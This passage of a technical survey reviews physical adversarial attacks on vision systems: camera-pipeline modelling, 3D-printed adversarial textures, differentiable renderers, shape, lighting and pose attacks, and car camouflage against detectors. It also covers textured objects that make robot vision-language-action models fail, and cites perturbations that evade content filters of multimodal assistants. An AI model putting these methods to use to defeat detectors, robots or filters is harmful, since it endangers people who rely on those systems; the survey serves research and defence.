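| Patch | Success before compression | Success after compression |
|---|---|---|
| No ISP model | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| Random ISP settings | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Worst-case ISP settings | 95.8% | 93.3% |

Compression made the two weaker patches much more effective. It also reduced the worst-case patch's advantage from 26 points to about 3, nearly cancelling the benefit of modelling the ISP. Compression may have made people harder to detect even without a patch, but the paper reports no figure for that case. In its digital tests, compression changed the detector's average precision by less than one point for every patch. Neither result suggests that a large printed patch needs special protection against JPEG, which agrees with Dziugaite and colleagues'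 finding that compression undoes small perturbations far more than large ones.

### Which stages matter

The camera model by Cheng and colleagues provides some of the best physical evidence, from a 72 by 50 cm patch that hides pedestrians at distances of 3.5 to 41 metres. It reproduces two sources of blur by averaging over a circle for the filter in front of the sensor and over a square for the area of each sensor cell. Both shapes have slightly soft edges so that gradient descent can adjust their size. Eight filters then alter sharpness, contrast, exposure, colour temperature and similar properties. Including a formula for haze, the model has only 15 adjustable values, which the researchers fitted by photographing 45 printed images at seven distances.

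Adding this model to the optimisation raised the average success rate from 22% to 65%. Strengthening the ordinary random changes in colour and noise lowered it, to 10% at three times their original strength and 8% at ten times. A broad range of random errors evidently could not replace an accurate model of how a distant pattern blurs and fades.

The 43-point gain came from the whole model, though, including haze and a more realistic way of shrinking the patch. To compare the parts, the researchers measured only how closely the simulated images matched real photographs. The error was 0.11 with the full model, 0.12 without the filters, 0.13 without the filters or camera blur, and 0.14 without the haze as well. Each removal raised the error by about the same amount, so these results don't show which part helped the attack most.

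Their patch also transferred well between cameras. The final version succeeded 74% of the time with the phone used for most of the tests, and 68% and 72% with two other phones. Phan and colleagues' perturbations lost far more effectiveness between ISPs, probably because they were faint and computed for one exact image. Camera differences apparently matter less for a large patch optimised over many scenes.

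The evidence for a single stage is clearest for denoising. It comes from the test with two simple ISPs, which was digital. Blur from the lens and sensor also matters, judging by the experiment with two lenses. The evidence for colour and tone settings is mixed. Random variation did not help Wei and colleagues' printed patch, while worst-case variation helped a great deal but also included denoising.

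Attackers model other stages mainly out of habit. They routinely randomise brightness, although in Kurakin and colleagues' digital tests brightness changes harmed perturbations much less than blur, noise or compression did. They also add Gaussian noise, but none of these physical experiments tests what happens without it, or with brightness-dependent noise instead. Nor do any test the effect of modelling the colour-filter mosaic or white balance. Video compression is a more serious gap. It rounds coefficients much as JPEG does, but also stores most frames as changes to neighbouring ones, so a patch may look different from frame to frame even when nothing moves. Phan, Wei, Cheng and their respective colleagues all measured success on still images, but many of the cameras such patches are meant to fool record compressed video.

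## Adversarial textures for 3D-printed objects

A patch works only while its side of the object faces the camera. An attacker can avoid this limitation by covering the object's whole surface with an adversarial texture and printing it in colour on a 3D printer. Athalye and colleagues made a turtle and a baseball this way, which they describe as the first 3D adversarial objects in the physical world.

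### How a texture becomes an image

A 3D model usually represents a surface as a mesh of small triangles. The colours come from a texture, a flat image wrapped around the mesh like a printed map around a globe. Each corner of a triangle has texture coordinates, two numbers that give the matching point on the image. The object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera.

To render the object, software finds the triangle visible at each pixel and blends the texture coordinates of the triangle's corners to get a point on the texture. It takes a colour from the texels nearest that point and multiplies it by a lighting factor, which depends on how directly the surface faces the light.

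If the shape, pose and light stay fixed, each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of texels plus a constant. A simple render is therefore linear in the texture:

$$\text{image} = Mx + b$$

Here $x$ lists the texels, and each row of $M$ gives the weight of every texel in one pixel. The constant $b$ holds whatever doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background.

Suppose a pixel takes 75% of its colour from a texel with value 0.8 and 25% from a texel with value 0.4, under a lighting factor of 0.6. Its value is

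$$0.6\,(0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4) = 0.42$$

so its row of $M$ contains 0.45 and 0.15. If the attacker's score has a gradient of 2 at this pixel, the first texel receives $0.45 \times 2 = 0.9$ and the second $0.15 \times 2 = 0.3$. Halving the light would halve both.

A texel usually contributes to several pixels, and its gradients add up. If a neighbouring pixel mixes the same two texels equally in the same light, its row is 0.3 and 0.3. With a gradient of −1 there, the totals are

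$$M^{\top} g = \begin{pmatrix}0.45 & 0.3\\0.15 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first texel helps the attack, but raising the second has no effect. Texels on the far side of the object have all-zero columns in $M$, so they get no gradient until another pose brings them into view.

For a texture of 1,024 by 1,024 texels and an image of 299 by 299 pixels, $M$ has about 94 billion entries per colour channel. But with bilinear interpolation, each row has at most four nonzero entries, so a computer needs to store fewer than 360,000 entries per channel.

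Ordinary renderers already compute the texture coordinates for each pixel. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output them, which let them build $M$ and $b$ without a renderer that computes gradients. This works only for the texture, because a change in shape, light or viewpoint changes $M$ itself. The linear formula also leaves out some effects of real light, such as light bouncing from one part of an object to another, which multiplies their colours together.

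### Optimising over poses

The 3D attack uses the EOT objective with rendering as the transformation:

1. Draw 40 random poses, and compute $M$ and $b$ for each.
2. Render the original and altered textures in every pose.
3. Average the EOT score over the 40 views, measuring the LAB distance between the two renders.
4. Send the gradient back through each $M$, take a small step, and clip the texture to valid colours.
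5. Replace at least eight of the poses with new ones, and return to step 2.

Reusing poses saves time because $M$ and $b$ don't depend on the texture, so an old pose needs only a new multiplication when the texture changes. With eight poses replaced per step, 1,000 steps take 8,032 pose calculations instead of 40,000. Each pose stays in the batch for about five steps on average, which leaves the optimiser little time to overfit to it.

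The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$ for each object and target class, and say they kept the smallest that still gave over 90% adversariality. This is odd, because a larger $\lambda$ penalises visible change more heavily, so an attacker who wants the faintest perturbation should keep the largest $\lambda$ that still gives over 90%. The researchers may have meant the largest.

The printed objects needed a wider transformation distribution than the simulated ones. All ranges are uniform, and colours run from 0 to 1.

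| Transformation | Range | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 | Both |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 | Both |
| Rotation | Any | Both |
| Plain background, each colour channel | 0.1 to 1.0 | Both |
| Brightness, added | −0.15 to 0.15 | Printed objects |
| Brightness, multiplied | 0.5 to 2.0 | Printed objects |
| Each colour channel, added | −0.15 to 0.15 | Printed objects |
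| Each colour channel, multiplied | 0.7 to 1.3 | Printed objects |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | Printed objects |

The colour ranges are very broad. The two multiplications alone can turn a mid-grey of 0.5 into anything from 0.175 to pure white, though the extremes are rare. The range of distances is narrow by comparison. The object looks only about 17% smaller at the far end than at the near end, so the optimisation doesn't prepare it for a camera across a room.

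### The simulated and printed results

For the simulation, Athalye and colleagues used ten 3D models (a barrel, baseball, dog, orange, turtle, clownfish, sofa, teddy bear, car and taxi) with 20 random target classes each. They tested each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses. For the physical test, they chose a random target for each of two objects, printed the objects, and took 100 photographs of each.

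| Object | Target class | Correct class | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 simulated textures, average | 83.4% | 1.1% | 15.5% |
| Printed turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Printed baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 10% | 31% |

The simulated textures' scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Since no texture can score above 100%, most must have scored above the average while some scored far below it. The average is also below the 90% threshold used in the search over $\lambda$, so some textures evidently missed that threshold at all four values of $\lambda$.

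Most of the other wrong answers were close to the target. After "rifle", Inception v3 most often called the turtle a revolver, a holster or an assault rifle. It often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The textures had apparently pushed the classifier towards classes related to the target even when they did not produce the target itself.

The results are weaker than the publicity suggested. labsix's announcement of its experiment, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), states that the turtle is classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". But the paper reports that the turtle was not classified as a rifle in 18 of 100 photographs, and the baseball was not classified as an espresso in 41 of 100.

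The paper doesn't explain why the baseball did worse. It also doesn't give simulated scores for the two printed textures, so we can't tell how much printing weakened either one.

### Colour in 3D prints

A common kind of colour 3D printer spreads a thin layer of powder, jets cyan, magenta, yellow and black binder onto it to fix the shape and colours, and repeats this until the object is complete, as *Preparation and Characterization of Color Photocurable Resins for Full-Color Material Jetting* explains. Material jetting printers build the object from resin instead.

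Colour 3D printers can print half a million colours but don't reproduce colours accurately, according to *Experimental Investigation of Color Reproduction Quality of Color 3D Printing*. *The development of a 3D colour reproduction system of digital impressions* tested a dental scanner together with a 3D printer. The scanner's colour error was acceptable alone, but the combined error was not. The inks respond nonlinearly to the requested colour, and that printer also used a white base material. On powder printers, pigment can soak across the boundary between two colours, which *Pigment Penetration Characterization of Colored Boundaries in Powder-Based Color 3D Printing* investigates. This would blur fine patterns as well as change their colours.

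Athalye and colleagues photographed their 3D print beside the original texture and a copy from an ordinary laser printer, and the photograph clearly shows the 3D print's colour error. Random colour changes during the optimisation were enough to overcome this error, at least for these objects. But the researchers didn't print a turtle optimised without those changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the changes helped. They also didn't measure how an attack varies between prints, even though that variation was their reason for randomising the colours.

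### What the photographs sample

In the simulated tests, a computer drew the poses at random. For the printed objects, the researchers varied the viewpoint by walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and they explicitly do not call these viewpoints random. The 82% success rate therefore applies to the photographs they took, and it might be different for a set with more low-angle shots.

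The classifier recognised the unaltered turtle and baseball prints in every photograph, but the ten unaltered models in only 68.8% of simulated views. Either the turtle and baseball are easier to recognise than the other models, or the photographs included fewer awkward views, such as the underside.

The photographs do include real backgrounds, shadows and camera processing. The classifier labelled three photographs taken in very different light as "rifle". According to the announcement, the objects still fooled the classifier against backgrounds that suited the true class, such as a baseball mitt. This is encouraging for the attacker because the optimisation had used only plain backgrounds.

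### Prints that fool other classifiers

Inception v3 dates from 2015 and picks the right class for 78.0% of ImageNet images. Athalye and colleagues don't report testing the turtle on any other classifier, and later work suggests that it might not have fooled a different one.

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong et al., 2023) compares two ways of optimising an object's colours. The direct method adjusts the colour and position of each vertex of the mesh. When objects were optimised this way against ResNet-101, that classifier assigned the target class to 99.9% of rendered views, but each of ten other classifiers did so for under 9%.

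Their own method starts from a few photographs of an object. It fits a 3D grid of features and a small neural network that turns those features into colours, then builds a mesh. During the attack, the optimiser changes the grid and the network's weights, so neighbouring points tend to change colour together. It also moves the mesh's corners slightly. Compared with changing the colours directly, this slightly lowered the success rate on ResNet-101, the original target, to 89.0%, but made it much higher on the other ten classifiers, where it ranged from 51.5% to 89.1%.

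Before printing, they unwrapped each mesh and saved its colours as a flat texture. They printed 20 objects, half of them optimised for ResNet-101 and half for DenseNet-121, and circled each one with a smartphone for about 20 seconds. This gave 200 frames per object on each of three backgrounds. The table shows how often a classifier chose the attacker's class, averaged over the backgrounds.

| Classifier | Objects made for ResNet-101 | Objects made for DenseNet-121 |
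|---|---|---|
| The one attacked | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Inception v3 | 55.5% | 34.8% |
| VGG-16 | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| Swin-B | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.0% | 27.6% |

Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are transformers, a newer design than the other classifiers in the table, but they were not consistently harder to fool. Swin-B was easier to fool than Inception v3 or VGG-16. The sample is smaller than it looks, though, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and each column covers only ten objects. The test also left out the objects' undersides.

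Switching rendering software sometimes lowered the success rate more than printing did. On ResNet-101, success fell from 89.0% in the renderer used for optimisation to 83.9% in Blender, about the same as for the printed objects, and to 60.7% in MeshLab. Huang and colleagues report no significant loss between renderers, which is hard to reconcile with the 28-point drop in MeshLab.

Making the objects look natural also weakened the attack. When the penalty on visible change had a tenth of its usual weight, success exceeded 80% on most classifiers, but the objects looked less natural. At ten times the usual weight, the lowest success rate was still above 30%.

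### Printed objects in front of robots

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) printed objects for a robot arm to pick up. The targets were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot simulator provides no gradient for an object's texture, so they rendered the object in separate software and pasted it into the simulator's image of the scene. The combined image again follows the linear model, with the simulator's image as $b$.

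The attack has to last through a whole task, which can take hundreds of frames. Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to frames where the scene was changing quickly, such as the moment of grasping. With OpenVLA, one of four models they tested, the robot failed in 24.1% of simulated tasks without an attack, 82.1% under an attack with equal weights, and 88.1% when the fast-changing frames got extra weight. With π0.5, a newer model, the attack raised failures from 2.8% to 69.3%. Repainting the object in a single plain colour raised OpenVLA's failure rate by less than nine percentage points, so an unfamiliar colour can't explain the result.

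They also optimised one colour for each corner of the mesh and blended between them, which gave a failure rate 4 to 11 percentage points higher than optimising the texture image directly. Huang and colleagues had found that colours chosen this way barely worked on other classifiers. The two results are compatible because making a robot fail in any way is much easier than making a classifier choose one particular class. Even so, textures made for OpenVLA caused failures in only 28% to 37% of tasks on π0.5.

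On the real arm, with 100 trials per task, the printed objects caused failures in about 67% of trials. A flat patch caused failures in 41% to 51%, or 50% to 57% when optimised with EOT. The EOT patch is the fairer comparison because the printed objects also used EOT, and their failure rate was about 10 to 18 points higher than the patch's.

3D printing also lets an attacker control an object's shape, which matters when the sensor measures more than colour. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) printed textured pieces to wear on the face, partly because depth and infrared cameras can easily detect a flat sticker. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) describes a printed object that fooled a real LiDAR-based detector through its shape rather than its texture.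 LiDAR measures distances with a laser.

The evidence on current general-purpose models comes mostly from digital images. Huang and colleagues showed renders of their objects to the captioning model BLIP, and the target class appeared in 32.3% of the captions. *Laundering AI Authority* reports that perturbations computed on public CLIP models also fool GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, with success rates of 22% to 100% in tests of identity manipulation and content-filter evasion. Those perturbations didn't have to survive colour printing or a change of viewpoint, so a printed object might fool the same models considerably less often.

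## Differentiable renderers: gradients for shape, light and viewpoint

The linear texture model gives no gradient for an object's shape, its pose or the light on it. To optimise any of these, an attacker needs a differentiable renderer. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) defines it as a renderer that can pass gradients from the image back to the camera, geometry, materials, lights and textures.

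A renderer has two main parts. The rasteriser works out which triangles of the mesh affect each pixel, and the shader computes the pixel's colour. Most shading formulas are smooth, so the rasteriser causes most of the difficulty in computing gradients.

### One edge and one pixel

Suppose a white triangle lies on a black background, with its right edge two pixel widths to the left of a pixel's centre. The pixel is black, with a value of 0, and stays black if the edge moves one pixel width to the right. Once the edge passes the pixel's centre, the value jumps to 1 and stays there. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so the gradient never shows the optimiser that moving the edge further would turn the pixel white. *GenDR* (2022) points out that ordinary renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but that this doesn't necessarily make their gradients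 useful.

Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, left the image as it was and invented a slope for the backward pass. They replaced the jump with a straight ramp from the vertex's current position to the position where the edge would reach the pixel's centre. If $\Delta x$ is the distance between those positions, $\Delta I$ the size of the jump, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at the pixel, the slope is

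$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} \Delta I / \Delta x & \text{if } g\,\Delta I < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the slope is 1/2 if brightening the pixel would lower the loss. If darkening it would lower the loss, the slope is zero because the pixel is already black. For a pixel inside the triangle, moving the vertex either way may uncover it, so the method computes a slope for each direction and adds the two.

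Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, changed the image as well. They gave each triangle a soft edge, so that its coverage of a pixel is

$$D = \text{sigmoid}\left(\pm \frac{d^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge. The sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside, and $\sigma$ sets the softness. For a single white triangle on black, the pixel's value can simply be $D$. These are the results for the example, with distances in pixel widths:

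| Method | Pixel's value | Slope as the edge approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rasteriser | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp in the backward pass | 0 | 0.50 |
| Soft edge, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Soft edge, $\sigma = 4$ | 0.27 | 0.20 |

A softer edge gives a stronger gradient at this distance but blurs the image, so the optimiser computes the correct gradient of an image that no camera would record. The ramp keeps the image sharp but uses the gradient of a different function, as the straight-through method does for JPEG rounding. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch can lead to uncontrolled optimisation.

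Another jump occurs when one surface passes in front of another. The ramp method sends no gradient to hidden triangles. Soft Rasterizer blends all the triangles at a pixel, giving triangle $j$ a weight proportional to $D_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)$, where $z_j$ is larger for nearer surfaces. If two triangles fully cover a pixel and have $z$ values of 0.6 and 0.5, then $\gamma = 0.1$ gives the hidden one about 27% of the weight. At the default $\gamma = 0.0001$, the hidden triangle's weight is effectively zero. Gradients therefore reach surfaces well behind the front one only if the user makes the object partly transparent.

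### Light on a matt surface

A matt surface reflects light equally in all directions, so its brightness depends on the angle of the light but not on the position of the camera. With one distant lamp and some background light, a common formula is

$$I = \rho\left(a + \ell \max(0,\, n \cdot s)\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the surface's own colour, $a$ the background light and $\ell$ the strength of the lamp. The normal $n$ is the direction the surface faces, $s$ is the direction towards the lamp, and both have length one. The derivative with respect to the light's direction is

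$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial s} = \rho\,\ell\,n \quad \text{if } n \cdot s > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ if } n \cdot s < 0$$

After each step, the attacker rescales $s$ to length one, so only the part of the gradient that turns the light has any effect.

Suppose $\rho = 0.8$, $a = 0.3$ and $\ell = 0.7$, and the lamp is 60° from the normal. The brightness is $0.8\,(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.52$. Turning the lamp one degree towards the normal adds about 0.0085, or about two levels on a 0–255 scale. The same turn changes every other lit part of the object, so the attacker can't use the lamp to adjust a single pixel.

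Real scenes have light from many directions. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) replaced the lamp with an integral over the whole sphere of directions. It described the incoming light by spherical harmonics, which are smooth patterns on a sphere, with 49 adjustable values per colour channel. The smoothness rules out most unrealistic lighting, but the formula leaves out cast shadows, shiny surfaces and light that bounces between surfaces.

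Shading also gives a gradient for shape, because moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it. If $h$ is the shortest vector from the opposite edge to the vertex $v$, the normal changes by

$$\frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = \frac{h\,n^{\top}}{\|h\|^2}$$

Moving one corner of a triangle 0.1 mm straight out of the surface tilts the triangle by 1.1° if it is 5 mm high, but by 5.7° if it is 1 mm high. In the example above, a tilt directly towards the lamp would brighten the larger triangle by about 2 levels and the smaller one by about 12. A finer mesh lets the attacker change the shading more for the same displacement, but the resulting bumps are harder to manufacture.

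### The first attacks on shape and light

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, changed surface normals, lighting and material (how the surface reflects light). They used 233 rendered images of objects that the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-34 labelled correctly. An attack succeeded if the classifier no longer gave the correct class. No colour value in the image could change by more than 18 levels out of 255. The last column compares the visible change with that of an ordinary pixel attack.

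| What changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Visible change (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | 100.0% | 99.6% | 1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% | 1.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% | 4.5 |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 4.5 |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4% | 94.9% | 3.2 |

Zeng and colleagues note that changing pixels individually amounts to repainting the surface point by point. On that reading, repainting was the most effective change, followed closely by altering the normals. But their optimiser could adjust the normal at each pixel separately, which gave it almost as much freedom as changing the pixels, and the normals did not have to fit together into a solid surface. Lighting and material affect the whole object at once. In a second test, on a model that answers questions about pictures, changing the lighting succeeded more often (48.7%) but still far less often than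 changing pixels (96.3%).

Liu, Tao and colleagues moved the mesh's vertices, so the altered normals belonged to a real surface. Their renderer assumes that an infinitesimal movement doesn't change which surface covers a pixel, so it ignores such changes. This avoids the problem of computing gradients at edges but restricts the attack to shading. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues objected that such tiny shape changes are effectively similar to texture changes.

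For a given object, Liu, Tao and colleagues chose 500 views that the classifier labelled correctly, attacked some of them, and measured how often the resulting perturbation fooled the classifier from other directions.

| Views attacked | Success on unseen views, lighting | Success on unseen views, shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

One possible reason is that new lighting alters the shading in every view, whereas a dent matters only when the camera can see it. But the lighting attack is hard to use outdoors, and adversarial lighting was harder to find when the researchers allowed only natural skylight with three adjustable values. They took real photographs only to test a defence. Training a classifier on adversarial lighting raised its accuracy on 500 photographs of oranges from 4.6% to 65.8%, while training on random lighting raised it to 40.4%.

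In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared shape and texture more directly. They used uniformly coloured meshes from seven classes, such as aeroplanes and chairs, with 72 combinations of camera and light for each class. Using Kato and colleagues' renderer, they tried to get each object classified as each of the other six classes by changing either its vertices or its colours.

Averaged over target classes, changing the shape succeeded 100.0% of the time on DenseNet and 99.8% on Inception v3, while changing the texture succeeded 99.8% of the time on DenseNet and 100.0% on Inception v3. These results don't show which kind of change is more effective, because all the rates are close to the maximum and the two kinds of change are measured in different units. The changes were subtle enough that people who saw an altered object for two seconds, then had to choose between the true class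 and the attacker's, chose the true class in 99.3% of trials.

Each of those attacks had to work in only one known view. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape over several views and measured the targeted attack's success on 20 new views from the same range of horizontal angles.

| Views used | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
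| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Even with 15 views, the attack failed about half the time across a 60° range, while Athalye and colleagues' simulated textures reached 83.4% with the object facing any direction. This difference may not be due to texture alone, because Athalye and colleagues kept drawing new poses during the optimisation, while Xiao and colleagues used a small fixed set. The steady improvement from 5 to 15 views suggests that Xiao and colleagues' shapes had overfitted. None of these early studies compares shape and texture at equal visibility over many views.

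### Moving to another renderer

A perturbation may exploit simplifications in the renderer used to compute it. Of the three groups, only Xiao and colleagues tested this. They rendered their altered shapes again with the same camera and light settings in Mitsuba, a slower, photorealistic program that simulates light bouncing between surfaces.

DenseNet misclassified 59.8% of the shapes and Inception v3 misclassified 60.9%. On Inception v3, the rate ranged from 32.1% for shapes made to resemble chairs to 83.3% for bicycles. The classifiers hardly ever chose the attacker's target class after the change of renderer. The shapes evidently still disrupted the classifiers but lost the precise shading that had produced the target class. Huang and colleagues' later attack kept most of its targeted success in other renderers, but it changed colours as well as shape.

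Xiao and colleagues then tried to attack a Mitsuba scene whose camera and light they didn't know:

1. Adjust the camera in the differentiable renderer until the object's outline matches the Mitsuba image.
2. Keep that camera and adjust five directional lights and a background light until the colours match.
3. Optimise the shape, adding small random changes to the estimated camera and light.
4. Render the new shape in the original Mitsuba scene.

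Step 3 is a narrow form of EOT, with a range meant to cover the errors in steps 1 and 2. The method made a classifier label an aeroplane as a hammerhead shark, and a reshaped rabbit figure made a detector miss a nearby chair. These single examples show that a targeted attack can carry over, but not how often it does.

### Keeping the shape smooth and printable

Without a penalty, an optimiser can move each vertex separately and produce a surface covered in spikes. Xiao and colleagues therefore penalise differences in displacement between connected vertices:

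$$L_{shape} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|^2$$

$\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ from its original position, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. If a vertex and all its neighbours move 1 mm in the same direction, the penalty between them is zero, but if the vertex moves alone, each neighbour adds to the penalty. This is similar to squared total variation, applied to displacements instead of colours.

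Kato and colleagues add a penalty of $(\cos\theta + 1)^2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between adjoining triangles. The penalty is 0 for a flat join (180°) and 1 for a right angle. They designed it for reconstructing objects from photographs, where the original shape is unknown. In an attack, it would round off corners the object should have. Xiao and colleagues' penalty doesn't smooth existing corners because it depends only on changes to the original shape.

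Neither penalty guarantees that the object can be manufactured. A smooth surface can still pass through itself or leave a wall too thin to print. The displacement penalty also allows large movements if they vary gradually, so an attacker may need to limit displacement as well. In one comparison, Liu, Tao and colleagues let each vertex move by at most 0.002 units along each axis. If the model were one unit wide and printed 10 cm wide, that limit would be 0.2 mm, roughly the thickness of one layer on many desktop 3D printers. Printing could therefore erase much of the perturbation.

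It would be more reliable to optimise only shapes the printer can make. The attacker could use a coarser mesh, or blur the displacements during the optimisation to match the printer's resolution. Shrestha and colleagues similarly used blurring to remove detail that a camera would miss.

Physical results for shape alone are harder to interpret than those for texture. Huang and colleagues' printed objects also had adversarial colours, and the printed object that fooled a LiDAR-based detector was tested with a sensor that doesn't rely on shading. Neither result shows whether small changes in shading survive printing and photography.

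### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can render images but can't differentiate the renderer can still search by trial and error. Alcorn and colleagues did this for pose, leaving each object's shape, texture and lighting unchanged. A pose has only six values, three for position and three for rotation. They tested the Inception v3 classifier on renders of 30 detailed 3D models, mostly of vehicles.

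They compared three methods, each starting from the best of 300 sampled poses and running for 100 iterations. The first was a random search that concentrated on promising distances from the camera. The second estimated the gradient by finite differences, changing one value $w_i$ at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

The third used gradients from Kato and colleagues' differentiable renderer. For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong classes that had come up most often in random poses, so they were relatively easy.

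| Method | Median rate of reaching the target class | Median highest probability for that class |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer did worst, and Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. They caution that its result isn't directly comparable with the other two, because the lighting and mesh detail differed slightly. The methods in the first two rows also used different numbers of renders. Alcorn and colleagues represented each angle by its sine and cosine, which gives nine values in total, so finite differences required 18 renders per step, while random search tried one new pose per iteration. Random search may therefore have done worse partly because it tried fewer poses.

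Finite differences suit pose because it has so few parameters. For a texture of 1,024 by 1,024 texels in three colours, one step would take about 6.3 million renders.

The search also works better when the attacker can change the pose freely. Alcorn and colleagues, for example, could turn a bus upside down. Zeng and colleagues instead penalised visible change. They used finite differences with the renderer Blender to adjust an object's position, rotation, colour and lighting, 14 values in all. They fooled AlexNet in only 14 of 102 cases and ResNet-34 in 6, although any wrong class counted as a success. Pixel attacks on the same images succeeded in 99 cases against AlexNet and all 102 against ResNet-34.

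This freedom makes failures easy to find. Inception v3 correctly classified the median object in only 3.09% of random poses, compared with an average of 83.2% in 36 ordinary views. Some of the random poses were extreme, such as a vehicle pressed up against the camera, but small rotations could also cause errors. The smallest sampled rotation that made the model misclassify an object it had classified correctly was typically 8° to 10°, depending on the axis.

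Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception v3 fooled AlexNet. This is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The result for the detector YOLOv3 is more informative, because it was right for 81.0% of the poses that Inception v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but for only 24.5% of those that had fooled Inception v3.

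The researchers filmed four real objects, including an umbrella and a street sign, and found frames from unusual angles that Inception v3 misclassified. An attacker often can't choose how an object will face the camera, but the same search can still help with a printed texture. It can find the poses in which the texture fails, so that the attacker can sample those poses more often during the optimisation.

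## Making rendered training views match real photographs

A texture can fool a detector in the renderer used to optimise it and fail almost everywhere else. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this loss of effectiveness for adversarial camouflage, a texture that covers most or all of an object's surface. They tested car textures from their own attack and three earlier ones, each in the rendering set-up that had produced it and in Unreal Engine 4, a game engine with realistic light and materials. All the textures targeted the detector YOLOv3, whose average precision (AP) was 99.57% on the car with its ordinary paint.

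| Attack | Renderer used for optimisation | AP in that renderer | AP in Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Older mesh renderer | 88.55% | 96.09% |
| FCA | Older mesh renderer | 52.05% | 92.28% |
| DTA | Neural network, simple texture projection | 16.91% | 41.95% |
| ACTIVE | Neural network, triplanar mapping | 1.28% | 7.29% |

FCA lost most of its effect. In another test with more camera positions, it did worse than a random pattern (76.92% against 70.01%). DAS had little effect to begin with, partly because it covers only part of the car.

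The comparison favours DTA and ACTIVE because their networks learned from images made in the same engine. Unreal Engine is also a simulation. But FCA's failure there still needs an explanation, since a real street is at least as complicated.

### What the older renderer left out

FCA and DAS used the mesh renderer by Kato and colleagues, which can't reproduce reflections or shadows. In Unreal Engine, reflections from the car's metallic paint hid most of both textures.

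Suppose a texture has light patches of 0.8 and dark ones of 0.2, and the lighting multiplies both by 0.7. A simple renderer shows 0.56 and 0.14, a difference of 0.42. If the paint also reflects a bright sky, and the reflection adds 0.8 to each patch, the values become 1.36 and 0.94. The camera records at most 1, so the difference shrinks to 0.06.

DTA's renderer included reflections and shadows, but it placed the texture inaccurately because it projected the pattern onto the car in a simple way that doesn't follow curved panels. In Unreal Engine, each panel therefore showed a somewhat different part of the pattern than it had during optimisation.

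### Networks that imitate a realistic renderer

A realistic renderer usually provides no gradient, but a neural network trained on its output does. CAMOU, an early attack, trained one network to imitate the renderer and the detector together. The network predicts the detector's score from a car's texture, and the attacker follows the gradient of that prediction. Because the network produces no image of the car, an error in the predicted score can misdirect the optimisation without leaving any visible sign. In tests by Suryanto and colleagues, YOLOv3's AP was 59.20% with CAMOU, barely below the 60.26% with an ordinary camouflage pattern.

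DTA, an earlier attack by much the same group, imitates only the renderer and keeps the real detector. Its network receives an image of the car painted plain grey and the new texture as it would lie on the car in that view. From the grey car, the network works out how light affects each pixel. ACTIVE's simplified version needs only two values per pixel, a multiplier $m$ and an added amount $a$:

$$\text{image} = m \odot \text{texture} + a$$

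In the example above, $m$ is 0.7 and $a$ is 0.8. The multiplier $m$ accounts for shading and shadow, while the added amount $a$ accounts for reflections and the parts of the car that the texture doesn't cover, such as the windows.

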